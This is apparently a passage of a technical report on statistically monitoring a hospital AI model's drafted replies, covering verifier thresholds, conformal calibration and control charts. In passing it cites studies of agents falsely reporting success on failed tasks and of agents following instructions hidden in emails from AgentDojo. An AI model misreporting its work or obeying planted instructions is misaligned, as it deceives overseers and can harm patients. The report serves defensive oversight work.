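The formula works with any strangeness score. A simple one is the distance to the most similar known messages, which a monitor can calculate before the assistant writes anything. Gupta and colleagues instead switch off more and more of a model's neurons until its answer changes, expecting answers to familiar questions to change later. They repeat this in three layers and combine the three p-values in a way that preserves the limit on false alarms. The method needs access to the model's internals and many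 extra answers per message, and GPT-4o checks whether the meaning of each answer has changed.

The tests covered two small medical models, one for eye care and one for mental health. The mental health model tended to connect even unrelated questions with mental health, which shows why such a check is useful. The method improved AUROC by 2% to 37%, but only over simpler versions of the same idea. False alarms stayed within the limit for the eye care model but exceeded it at some of the looser thresholds for the mental health model.

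How unusual a message is also doesn't determine whether the answer is wrong. The assistant may answer an unusual message correctly, or double the dose in reply to a routine question.

### Choosing signals for the hospital

| Signal | Access | Extra work per draft | During generation? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities | Almost none | Yes | Errors written without hesitation |
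| Stated confidence | Text | One short question | No | High confidence in wrong answers |
| Verifier or judge | Text, and the record if supplied | One reading by a second model | Yes, with repeated readings | False alarms, and errors outside its training |
| Probe | Activations | Almost none | Yes, even before the first word | Real facts wrongly combined |
| Unusual-input test | Text or activations, depending on the score | From one comparison to many extra answers | Before it, if the score needs only the message | Wrong answers to ordinary questions |

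The hospital should build its monitor around a verifier that reads the patient's message, the record and the finished draft. The hospital already plans to check finished drafts before sending them, so it doesn't need the speed of a probe. It needs to detect when a draft gives a real drug and a real dose that don't belong to this patient, and only a verifier, of the five options, can compare the draft directly with the record. This would take 20,000 readings a day. The hospital should train or at least select the verifier on its own graded drafts, and prefer one that returns a score rather than a verdict.

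If the supplier returns token probabilities, the hospital should record the lowest one among the drug names and doses in each draft, since this takes almost no extra computation. It should not use the model's stated confidence to decide which drafts to send. If the hospital runs an open model, a probe is worth adding, mainly to catch invented clinics, drugs and references. A simple distance test can pick out the most unusual messages to go straight to staff, since the hospital has little evidence of how well the verifier works on them.

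The hospital's specification allows false alarms on 1% of sound drafts and requires a detection rate of 90%. On medical text, the best probe in Obeso and colleagues' tests detected 71% of invented details at a false alarm rate of 10%. Those figures are for individual details, not whole drafts, and a verifier with access to the record may do better, but the hospital may well find that no threshold on a single score meets both requirements.

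## Setting the threshold for a single response

To turn its verifier's scores into alarms, the hospital has to choose a threshold. Suppose a low threshold detects 80% of bad drafts and flags 5% of sound ones, while a high threshold detects 50% of bad drafts and flags 0.5% of sound ones.

| Per day | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Bad drafts missed | 40 | 100 |
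| Sound drafts flagged | 990 | 99 |
| Precision | 13.9% | 50.3% |
| Nursing time at 3 minutes per alarm | 57.5 hours | 10 hours |

Neither threshold meets the hospital's specification, which allows 20 misses and 198 false alarms a day. The low threshold exceeds both limits. The high one stays within the false alarm limit but misses five times as many bad drafts as the hospital allows.

### Why rare errors lower precision

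A false alarm rate of 5% sounds small, but it applies to 19,800 sound drafts, while the detection rate applies to only 200 bad ones. If π is the base rate (the share of drafts that are bad), R₁ the detection rate and R₀ the false alarm rate, then

precision = πR₁ / (πR₁ + (1 − π)R₀).

With a base rate of 1%, there are 99 sound drafts for every bad one. The detection rate therefore has to be 99 times the false alarm rate for half of the alarms to be correct. A monitor that detects 90% of bad drafts can flag only about 0.9% of sound ones.

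Tests that contain many bad cases hide this problem. If half of the test drafts were bad, the low threshold would have a precision of 94%. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for attacked or abnormal agents. Bad cases made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. The researchers then tested their own detectors. One had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. At the hospital's 1%, the same detection and false alarm rates would give about 25 false alarms for each real one.

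Precision also depends on which sound cases the monitor checks. The detector's precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the share of harmless runs that looked suspicious was changed. The precision of the hospital's monitor could fall during a week when more patients ask about complicated drug combinations, even if the assistant makes no more mistakes than usual.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

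An operator who can compare the harm of a miss with the cost of a false alarm can choose between the thresholds directly. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm, and c_M the extra cost of missing a bad draft instead of catching it. The average cost per draft at threshold t is

πc_M(1 − R₁(t)) + (1 − π)c_F R₀(t),

and the best threshold is the one that makes this smallest.

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 60 more bad drafts and adds 891 false alarms, or 14.85 for each extra bad draft caught. The low threshold is better if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At three minutes per review, 15 false alarms take about 45 minutes of nursing time, which seems reasonable for catching a seriously wrong draft. If the hospital decided that a miss was only ten times as bad, the high threshold would be better.

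If the score were a reliable probability p that the draft is bad, the hospital could apply the rule to each draft and flag it whenever

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M).

If a miss is 30 times as harmful as a false alarm, the monitor would flag any draft with more than a 3.2% chance of being bad. Few scores estimate that chance reliably enough, so it is safer to set the threshold by comparing measured detection and false alarm rates.

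The cost rule also requires the base rate, which the hospital knows only roughly. Its sample of 1,000 graded drafts was consistent with base rates from 0.5% to 1.8%. As the base rate rises across that range, the break-even point between the two thresholds falls from about 30 false alarms per extra catch to 8. The hospital's 1% false alarm budget avoids this problem, because the hospital can find the threshold that detects the most within the budget without knowing the base rate. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* calls this way of choosing a threshold the Neyman–Pearson criterion.

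### Why AUROC can't choose a threshold

AUROC measures how well a score ranks bad cases above sound ones. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag thousands of sound drafts a day, and doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of error does or how common bad cases are.

A monitor can have an excellent AUROC and still be useless at a threshold that keeps false alarms within the hospital's limit. Suppose 198 sound drafts score higher than every bad draft, and the other 19,602 score lower than every bad draft. A randomly chosen bad draft then scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But the hospital would reach its limit of 198 false alarms before it caught any bad drafts.

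Comparing monitors at the same number of alarms is more useful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) does this for agents that report success on tasks they have failed. When each method could flag 10% of runs, a simple detector caught 72% of the false successes, while the best language model judge caught 13%. Half of the detector's alarms were correct, which implies that about 7% of runs were false successes. If 1% of runs were false successes, about 12% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates.

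### A threshold that holds on average

To keep the false alarm rate within a limit, the hospital needs a calibration set of graded drafts that the verifier was not trained on. If the limit is 5% and the hospital sets the threshold so that 5% of the sound drafts in this set exceed it, the true false alarm rate may still be above 5%, because the threshold partly fits chance variation in the sample. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with 1,000 cases each, about half of them sound. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true false alarm rate below 5%.

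Conformal risk control corrects for this on average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious setting that satisfies

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(t) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration cases, R̂(t) is their average loss at threshold t, B is the largest possible loss and α is the budget. For false alarms, the cases are sound drafts, and the loss is 1 if the monitor flags the draft and 0 if it doesn't. If k(t) sound drafts score above t, the rule is to take the lowest t for which

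(k(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The rule works because a new sound draft is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when ranked with the calibration drafts. The chance that it lands in the top k + 1 places, and so exceeds the threshold, is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

Suppose the hospital has 19 sound drafts with these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.19, 0.22, 0.25, 0.29, 0.34, 0.41, 0.52, 0.66, 0.83.

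| False alarm budget | Calibration drafts that may exceed the threshold | Flag new drafts that score above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.41 |

For the 10% budget, one draft scores above 0.66, which gives (1 + 1)/20, or exactly 10%. A 5% budget needs at least 19 drafts. With 18, even a threshold that flagged none of them would give 1/19, or 5.3%.

The method also works for losses other than 0 and 1. The hospital could count a false alarm as 1 if it delays a reply to an urgent message and 0.2 otherwise. But the loss must never rise as the threshold becomes more cautious. Precision doesn't meet this condition, because raising the threshold can remove more correct alarms than false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*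 (2026) shows that the guarantee requires stability instead, meaning roughly that adding one case barely changes the chosen threshold. The guarantee therefore extends to some losses that rise and fall.

### A threshold that holds for most calibration sets

Conformal risk control limits the average false alarm rate over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, but the hospital draws only one. With 19 sound drafts and a threshold at the highest score, the chance that the actual false alarm rate exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. The chance that it exceeds 10% is 14%, in which case the hospital would have at least 1,980 false alarms a day instead of the 990 it planned for.

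Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stronger guarantee. They calculate an upper confidence bound U(t), which the true rate at threshold t exceeds with probability at most δ, and choose

t̂ = the lowest t for which U(t′) ≤ α at every t′ ≥ t.

With δ = 5%, the resulting threshold keeps the true false alarm rate within the budget for at least 95% of calibration sets. For false alarms, which either happen or don't, the bound comes from the binomial distribution. A threshold that k of the n sound drafts exceed is acceptable if

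Σ C(n, i) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer false alarms in the calibration set if the true rate were as high as α. A small value means a rate that high is implausible. Tong and colleagues derive the same condition from the ranks of the scores.

The strictest threshold flags no calibration drafts at all, so k = 0 and the condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. This gives the minimum number of sound drafts:

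n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

| False alarm budget | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

With the 19 scores above, the hospital can't set a threshold for a 5% or 10% budget at 95% confidence. It can set one for a 20% budget, but the threshold is 0.83 instead of 0.41.

The choice of bound also affects how many sound drafts are needed. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound, adds √(log(1/δ)/2n) to the measured rate. For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, it requires about 600 sound drafts with no false alarms, ten times as many as the binomial bound. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial bound for yes-or-no losses.

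When the calibration set is the minimum size, the threshold is the highest score of any sound draft, so the monitor may detect very little. A larger set allows a lower threshold. With 2,000 sound drafts and a 1% budget, the average rule allows 19 of them to exceed the threshold and the confidence rule allows 12.

The hospital should probably use the average rule for false alarms. With 2,000 sound drafts, the true rate would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of 1%. A 1% rate means 44 false alarms a day, which take about two hours to review. These false alarms are inconvenient but not dangerous, and the lower threshold catches more bad drafts.

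### Limiting misses as well

Either rule can limit misses instead. The hospital calibrates on bad drafts, counts those the monitor fails to flag, and picks the highest threshold that keeps that count within the budget. The stronger guarantee is worth having here because exceeding the limit harms patients.

Finding enough bad drafts is difficult. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than 10% of bad drafts, the hospital needs a sample of at least 29 bad drafts, and the threshold must catch all of them. If 1% of drafts are bad, clinicians would have to grade about 2,900 random drafts to find 29 bad ones.

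The false alarm budget sets a minimum threshold, and the miss budget sets a maximum. If the minimum is no higher than the maximum, any threshold between them meets both budgets. Otherwise the hospital needs a better score, a looser budget or more data.

### Scores with only a few values

Language models that act as judges often give round numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two models for the probability that an email was phishing. Across 39,935 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 11 different values and GPT-4o gave 10. As with semantic entropy, a threshold on so few values allows only a few possible false alarm rates.

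The researchers compared conformal calibration, which uses the ranking rule above, with three ordinary ways of setting a threshold to keep the false alarm rate within 1%. All three produced a false alarm rate of 4.0% for Claude. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5% for Claude and from 88.7% to 56.4% for GPT-4o.

The paper attributes the overshoot to the coarse scores. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because the ordinary methods used 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true rate of 4% would have flagged about 68 of them. The cause could well be a rule that flags scores "at or above" a value instead of "above" it, since that rule also flags every email tied at that value. The hospital should use the same rule in calibration and in service.

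More varied scores also help. The researchers ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three scores for each email. The number of distinct values rose from 33 for a single random run to 105, and detection rose from 28.5% to 73.2% with almost the same false alarm rate. The hospital could do the same with 40,000 extra verifier readings a day. Breaking ties at random needs no extra readings and raised GPT-4o's detection to 80%, but 17.2% of its decisions then depended on the random draw. A nurse would find it hard to explain why the monitor flagged a draft once and passed it the next time.

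### Calibrated thresholds on live answers

Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on text that a model was still writing. A verifier scored the text at each step, and the monitor raised an alarm at the first score past the threshold. They calibrated the threshold on whole answers, so it already accounted for repeated checks.

The experiments used maths problems from the MATH collection, conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, and single replies from the FineHarm set. On the maths problems, the monitored models were Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The verifier was a model trained to judge individual steps of a solution.

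The researchers compared the thresholds with a more complex method called e-valuator, which treats each new score as evidence in a continuing statistical test. After each step, it calculates

M = (probability of these scores if the answer is wrong) / (probability of these scores if it is right).

If M is exact, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α on a correct answer is at most α, however many steps the answer takes. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm when M reaches 1/α and keep its false alarm rate within α. In practice, the probabilities used to compute M must be estimated from data. With Mistral-7B, the false alarm rate exceeded targets of 5% and 10%. A second version, which sets its cutoff using held-out correct answers, kept the rate within target.

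The simple thresholds flagged wrong maths solutions about halfway through, much earlier than the sequential tests did. The sequential tests caught more wrong solutions in some settings, but the simple thresholds caught more on FineHarm. The results favour the simple method, especially for the hospital, which checks finished drafts and so has little use for a sequential test.

The choice of score made a larger difference. With Mistral-7B and a false alarm target of about 30%, the monitor detected over 90% of wrong solutions when it used the verifier, but only about 50% when it used the model's own token probabilities. Calibration kept false alarms within the target for both scores, but it couldn't improve the weaker score's detection rate. Even the better result would be of little use to the hospital, because a 30% false alarm rate would produce 5,940 false alarms a day. If the monitor caught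 180 bad drafts, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

### High AUROC, no detections

Gao tested calibrated thresholds on probes and found that the thresholds can fail in several ways. In one experiment, an agent built on the small model Qwen2.5-7B worked through cases from AgentDojo, the collection with attacks hidden in material such as emails. The agent attempted each case ten times. After the agent read the hidden instruction, a monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack.

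One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at 10% it caught four. Part of the gap between the high AUROC and these low detection rates arises because the AUROC is computed over single attempts, whereas the threshold applies to the highest score among a case's attempts. One unusually high score among several safe attempts is enough to raise the threshold.

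Other monitors in the experiment had the opposite problem. Gao set their 10% thresholds on 100 sound cases, with 95% confidence that the true rate of false alarms would be below 8.9%. On the test cases, the rate was 18.7% for a probe that read only the last token and 20.0% for a monitor that combined this probe with features of the text. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a rate at least as high as the probe's. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may explain the mismatch.

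In another experiment, on agents that operate business software through a browser, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent sound cases for calibration. A 10% false alarm budget needs at least 29, so the monitor had no valid threshold and raised no alarms. Reporting only its 0% false alarm rate would have made this look like a success.

Gao's other two tests went better. Monitors that combined probes with text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and at 5% thresholds they detected 64% and 72% of the target cases. In the second of these tests, Gao also trained a probe specifically for false alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Similar training for the 5% threshold reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so this kind of training doesn't reliably improve detection.

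These experiments show why the hospital should ask a supplier for detection and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold, counted per draft, instead of an AUROC. They don't show that probes generally fail, because the AgentDojo test had fewer unsafe cases than Gao had planned, and both agent tests used one layer of one small model.

### What the guarantees assume

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration drafts and new drafts are exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled them together, nobody could tell which were new. The confidence bound requires the stronger assumption that all the drafts are independent and come from the same source.

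Several drafts to one patient are not independent. If 2,000 graded drafts came from 400 patients, the hospital would have less evidence than the formula assumes, so it should use one randomly chosen draft per patient. It should also sample from all drafts, not only those that nurses reviewed after alarms. The sound drafts in that group would have unusually high scores, which would make the threshold too high.

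The guarantee weakens when new drafts come from a different source. Bista and colleagues calibrated a small classifier to a target false alarm rate of 1% on legitimate emails from one collection, but the rate was 2.1% on another. They also give an upper bound of α + ε on the false alarm rate, which holds if the score was fixed in advance and the two distributions differ by at most ε in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event). The bound is hard to use because the hospital doesn't know ε for next month's messages.

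Wrong labels can also make the threshold too high. Suppose clinicians overlook ten bad drafts with high scores and count them among the 2,000 sound ones. The average rule lets 19 drafts exceed the threshold, but only nine of them would be sound. The true false alarm rate would then be about 0.5% instead of 1%, and the monitor would miss more bad drafts than necessary. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a method that corrects for such errors by lowering the threshold. This is useful for the hospital because clinicians often disagree about which drafts are seriously wrong.

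The hospital also has to decide which score to use before calibrating. If it tries ten verifiers on the same calibration set and keeps the one with the best result, the guarantee no longer applies. It should choose the verifier on one set of graded drafts and set the threshold on another.

### Groups that an average hides

Both guarantees cover sound drafts as a whole, so neither is certain to hold within a small group such as the hospital's Spanish speakers. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-based monitor stayed within budget at the 5% threshold, with an overall false alarm rate of 2.7%. Both false alarms were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%, though two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

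Differences between groups also appear in larger data sets. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) used conformal prediction to produce ranges for figures in a US medical survey, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. One standard version fell short of 90% for white patients and exceeded it for non-white patients. Calibrating each group separately achieved 90% for both.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) explains that no method can give such a guarantee for every individual patient without assumptions about the data. Separate calibration can give one for groups named in advance, but the usual obstacle is too little data. If 5% of the hospital's sound drafts are in Spanish, 2,000 sound drafts include about 100 Spanish ones, which is just enough to meet a 1% budget on average but far short of the 299 needed to meet it with 95% confidence.

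Thresholds from small groups are also erratic. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) gives an example in which a group has ten calibration cases and the target is 90%, and the method has about an 11% chance of achieving less than 80%. In predictions about Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that separate calibration could shrink the range for a rare group to a fifth of its usual width while missing that group's true values. Its remedy is to use the range for all patients as a minimum. For the hospital, this would mean using the higher of the group's threshold and the general one.

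But with a higher threshold for Spanish drafts, the monitor would also miss more bad ones. A false alarm delays a Spanish-speaking patient by up to half an hour, while a miss could leave them with a dangerous dose. The hospital should keep the general threshold for Spanish drafts, even if it produces more false alarms there, until it has graded enough bad Spanish drafts to know what the monitor would miss at a higher one.

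## Detecting a change across many responses with control charts

A threshold for single drafts can't detect a rise in the share of bad drafts, for example from 1% to 2% after a model update. The hospital needs a stream-level monitor, such as a control chart, to detect that change.

### Common and special causes

Suppose clinicians grade a random sample of 200 drafts a day. They might find one bad draft on Monday and four on Tuesday even if the system hasn't changed, because patients ask different questions and the model's wording is partly random. Quality engineers call these sources of variation common causes. A special cause is something new, such as a model update or a broken connection to the patient records. A control chart should raise an alarm only for special causes.

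Reacting to common causes can make a process worse. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains that unnecessary adjustments, which the statistician W. Edwards Deming called "tampering", make the output more variable. Hospital staff would be tampering if they rewrote the assistant's instructions after every Tuesday with four bad drafts.

Engineers use a chart in two phases. In the set-up phase, they collect measurements while the process seems to be working normally, and calculate the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. They investigate outliers, remove those with a known special cause, and recalculate μ and σ. In the monitoring phase, they keep the resulting limits fixed and compare each new measurement with them.

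### The Shewhart chart and its run length

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a measurement x falls outside

μ ± 3σ.

If the measurements are independent and normally distributed, and nothing has changed, each one has a probability p = 0.0027 of falling outside. For the first false alarm to come at measurement n, the previous n − 1 must fall inside, which gives a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p. The average run length (ARL) is therefore

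ARL = Σ n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹p = 1/p = 1/0.0027 ≈ 370.

The same formula gives the detection delay. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the upper limit is 2σ above the new mean and the lower limit is 4σ below it. The probability that a measurement falls outside the limits is now 0.0228, so the chart takes 1/0.0228, or about 44, measurements on average to raise an alarm.

Engineers have tried to speed up detection with run rules, which add alarms for certain patterns inside the limits. The best known come from a 1956 handbook by the Western Electric Company. They trigger an alarm if any of these occurs on one side of the mean: two of three consecutive points more than 2σ away, four of five more than 1σ away, or eight in a row at any distance. But ordinary variation also produces these patterns. With all the rules in use, the average run length between false alarms falls from 370 points to about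 92, making false alarms about four times as common.

### Charts that accumulate evidence

A Shewhart chart without run rules ignores everything but the latest measurement. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations instead. It converts each measurement to standard deviations from the mean, y = (x − μ)/σ, and calculates

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when C⁺ exceeds h. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects decreases. The constant k is usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect, and a larger h gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. The chart resets any negative sum to zero because, as Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control*, a negative sum only means that recent data look normal. Without this reset, a good month could push the sum far below zero and delay the alarm for a later fault.

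In the textbook chapter's example, seven measurements come from a process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and eight more come after the mean has risen to about 56.5. None of the 15 falls outside the Shewhart limits of 35 and 65. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises an alarm at the 12th measurement, the fifth after the change.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart gives recent measurements more weight:

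zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁, starting from z₀ = μ.

With λ = 0.2, the latest measurement has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. After the first few measurements, the limits settle at

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)).

A small λ makes the chart behave like a CUSUM, and λ = 1 makes it a Shewhart chart. The table gives average run lengths from the textbook chapter.

| Shift in the mean | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | EWMA, λ = 0.4, L = 2.959 |
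|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of about three standard deviations or more, so engineers often run both. In the hospital, a Shewhart chart would quickly detect a lost connection to the patient records, while a CUSUM would be better at detecting an update that made the assistant slightly worse.

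A CUSUM can also restart at h/2 instead of zero after a repair, so that it signals sooner if the repair did not work. It then detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 6.4 measurements instead of 10.4, while the average run length between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The hospital could use this head start after it returns to an earlier version of the model.

### Setting the false alarm budget in time

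An average run length of 370 means about one false alarm a year if the chart has one point a day. If the hospital charted the verifier's score for each of its 20,000 daily drafts, the same limits would produce 20,000/370, or about 54, false alarms a day. The hospital should therefore decide how much time it wants between false alarms and convert that time into a number of observations.

Suppose the operators of a system that produces 20,000 drafts a day accept one false alarm per million drafts, or one every 50 days. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a Shewhart chart would need limits at 4.9σ and would take about 20,000 drafts, a full day's output, to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h of about 12.6 would have the same false alarm rate and detect the shift after about 26 drafts.

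The CUSUM does so well because raising its threshold increases the time between false alarms exponentially but the detection delay only linearly, as Wang and Xie (2022) show in *Sequential change-point detection*. A service with many observations can therefore use a very strict threshold without greatly delaying detection.

### A CUSUM on audited drafts

A graded draft is either bad or sound, so the hospital can't treat the grades as normally distributed measurements. It can use a CUSUM whose steps compare how likely each result is under two error rates. To detect a rise from p₀ = 1% to p₁ = 2%, the steps are

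- for a bad draft, ln(p₁/p₀) = ln(0.02/0.01) = +0.693
- for a sound draft, ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = ln(0.98/0.99) = −0.0102.

About 68 sound drafts lower the sum as much as one bad draft raises it, so the sum tends to rise when more than 1.44% of drafts are bad. A short run might look like this.

| Audited drafts | Change | Sum afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sound | Stays at zero | 0 |
| 1 bad | +0.693 | 0.693 |
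| 40 sound | −0.406 | 0.287 |
| 1 bad | +0.693 | 0.980 |
| 20 sound | −0.203 | 0.777 |
| 1 bad | +0.693 | 1.470 |

Wang and Xie prove that a threshold of b gives an average of more than eᵇ audits between false alarms. Before a change, the expected next value of the ratio of the two likelihoods equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the ratio starts at 1, the probability that it reaches eᵇ before the sum falls back to zero is at most 1 in eᵇ. The chart therefore starts from zero at least eᵇ times on average before a false alarm, and each start takes at least one audit. A threshold of ln 10,000, or 9.21, guarantees an average of at least 10,000 audits between false alarms, which is 50 days at 200 audits a day.

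The delay depends on the average step after the change:

0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0102 = 0.0039.

This average, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly evidence of the change accumulates. Dividing 9.21 by the unrounded value gives roughly 2,350 audits, or 12 days. In that time the assistant would write about 2,400 more bad drafts than usual. If the change were larger, so that 5% of drafts were bad, the same chart would need only about 370 audits, or two days.

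The guarantee of 10,000 audits is a very loose minimum. A sharper formula in Wang and Xie implies about 4 million audits between false alarms at this threshold, or 55 years, so the hospital can use a lower threshold. The figures below are approximate, and the hospital should check them by simulation.

| Threshold | Audits between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Audits to detect a rise to 2% | Delay |
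|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.35 | 10,000 | 50 days | 670 | 3.4 days |
| 5.2 | 71,000 | About a year | 1,130 | 5.7 days |
| 9.21 | 4 million | 55 years | 2,160 | 11 days |

A threshold of 5.2 seems the best choice here. Its delay is half that of the strictest threshold, and staff can easily investigate one false alarm a year.

A Shewhart chart of the daily number of bad drafts would be simpler than a CUSUM but slower to detect a change. With 200 audits a day, the expected number is 2 and the upper limit is 6.2, so seven or more bad drafts in a day would raise an alarm. The chart would give a false alarm about every 233 days and detect the rise to 2% in an average of 9.2 days. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate would take about 5.1 days. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed in 1999 that a CUSUM of single items is also faster than a CUSUM of grouped results.

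### Charting flags instead of audits

At three minutes per draft, 200 audits a day would take 10 hours of clinicians' time. The verifier already scores every draft, so the hospital could instead chart the number of flagged drafts without adding to clinicians' work.

A verifier that exactly met the hospital's specification would flag 378 drafts a day. If the share of bad drafts doubled and the verifier's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag 556 a day, of which 360 would be bad and 196 sound. The hospital could notice a jump that large within a day, whereas the audits would take almost six days to reveal the change.

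However, the flag rate is only a proxy for the error rate. If an update caused a new kind of error that the verifier couldn't detect, the assistant could write 200 more bad drafts a day and the verifier would still flag about 378. The flag rate can also rise when patients start asking about unfamiliar drugs, even if every draft is sound. The hospital should use the flag chart as an early warning that prompts extra audits, and rely on the audit chart to detect changes in the error rate. The audits must cover a random sample of all drafts, not only flagged ones.

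### Limits estimated from too little data

Textbooks calculate run lengths as if engineers knew the true mean and standard deviation. In practice, engineers estimate both in the set-up phase, often from 25 groups of four or five measurements. In simulations in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the estimated standard deviation was too low half the time, and more than 10% too low in about one case in ten. An estimate 10% too low puts the 3σ limits at 2.7σ, which cuts the average run length between false alarms from 370 to 144.

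The chapter recommends widening the limits to allow for this. The method, by Gandy and Kvaløy, repeatedly resamples the set-up data to measure how much the estimates could vary, then sets limits that achieve the intended run length with 90% probability. In an example with 100 set-up measurements, this raised L for the EWMA chart from 2.938 to 3.384. Gandy and Kvaløy found that such adjustments delay detection only slightly.

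Estimation error is a more serious problem for the hospital because bad drafts are rare. Based on its sample of 1,000 graded drafts, the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the rate had been 1.5% all along, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5.2 would raise a false alarm about every 17 days. Auditing 200 drafts a day for two months would provide about 12,000 graded drafts and narrow the range to roughly 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate.

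### Errors that come in clusters

A chart that assumes independent drafts will also raise too many false alarms if errors cluster. For example, if the assistant misreads a patient's record and repeats the mistake in three replies to that patient, the chart counts one fault as three independent errors.

Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the effect of correlation between neighbouring results for a process with 1% bad items, using a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise to 2.5%. They assumed each result depends only on the one before it. With a correlation of 0.10, an item has a 10.9% chance of being bad if the previous one was bad, and a 0.9% chance otherwise.

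| Correlation between neighbouring results | Average number of items between false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,249 |
| 0.05 | 18,465 |
| 0.10 | 12,661 |
| 0.20 | 6,988 |

An engineer can raise the threshold to restore the false alarm rate, but this slows detection. Mousavi and Reynolds instead make each step depend on the previous result. If the hospital's results had a correlation of 0.20, a bad draft after a sound one would still add 0.693 to the running total, but a bad draft after another bad one would add only 0.04, because the second error is weak evidence of a general change. When they compared the charts at this correlation and with equal false alarm rates, the new chart detected a rise from 1% to 2% in 896 items, while the ordinary CUSUM took 1,115.

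The hospital can mostly avoid the problem in its audits by selecting drafts at random. If it picks 200 of 20,000, it will seldom pick two from the same conversation. A chart of every draft's score would include all the drafts from each conversation, so the hospital should chart only one result per conversation.

### Limits that are too narrow for large samples

The flag chart's problem is its large sample. With n = 20,000 drafts a day and p = 1.89% flagged, the usual formula for the standard deviation of a daily count, √(np(1 − p)), gives about 19 flags, so the 3σ limits are about 320 and 436.

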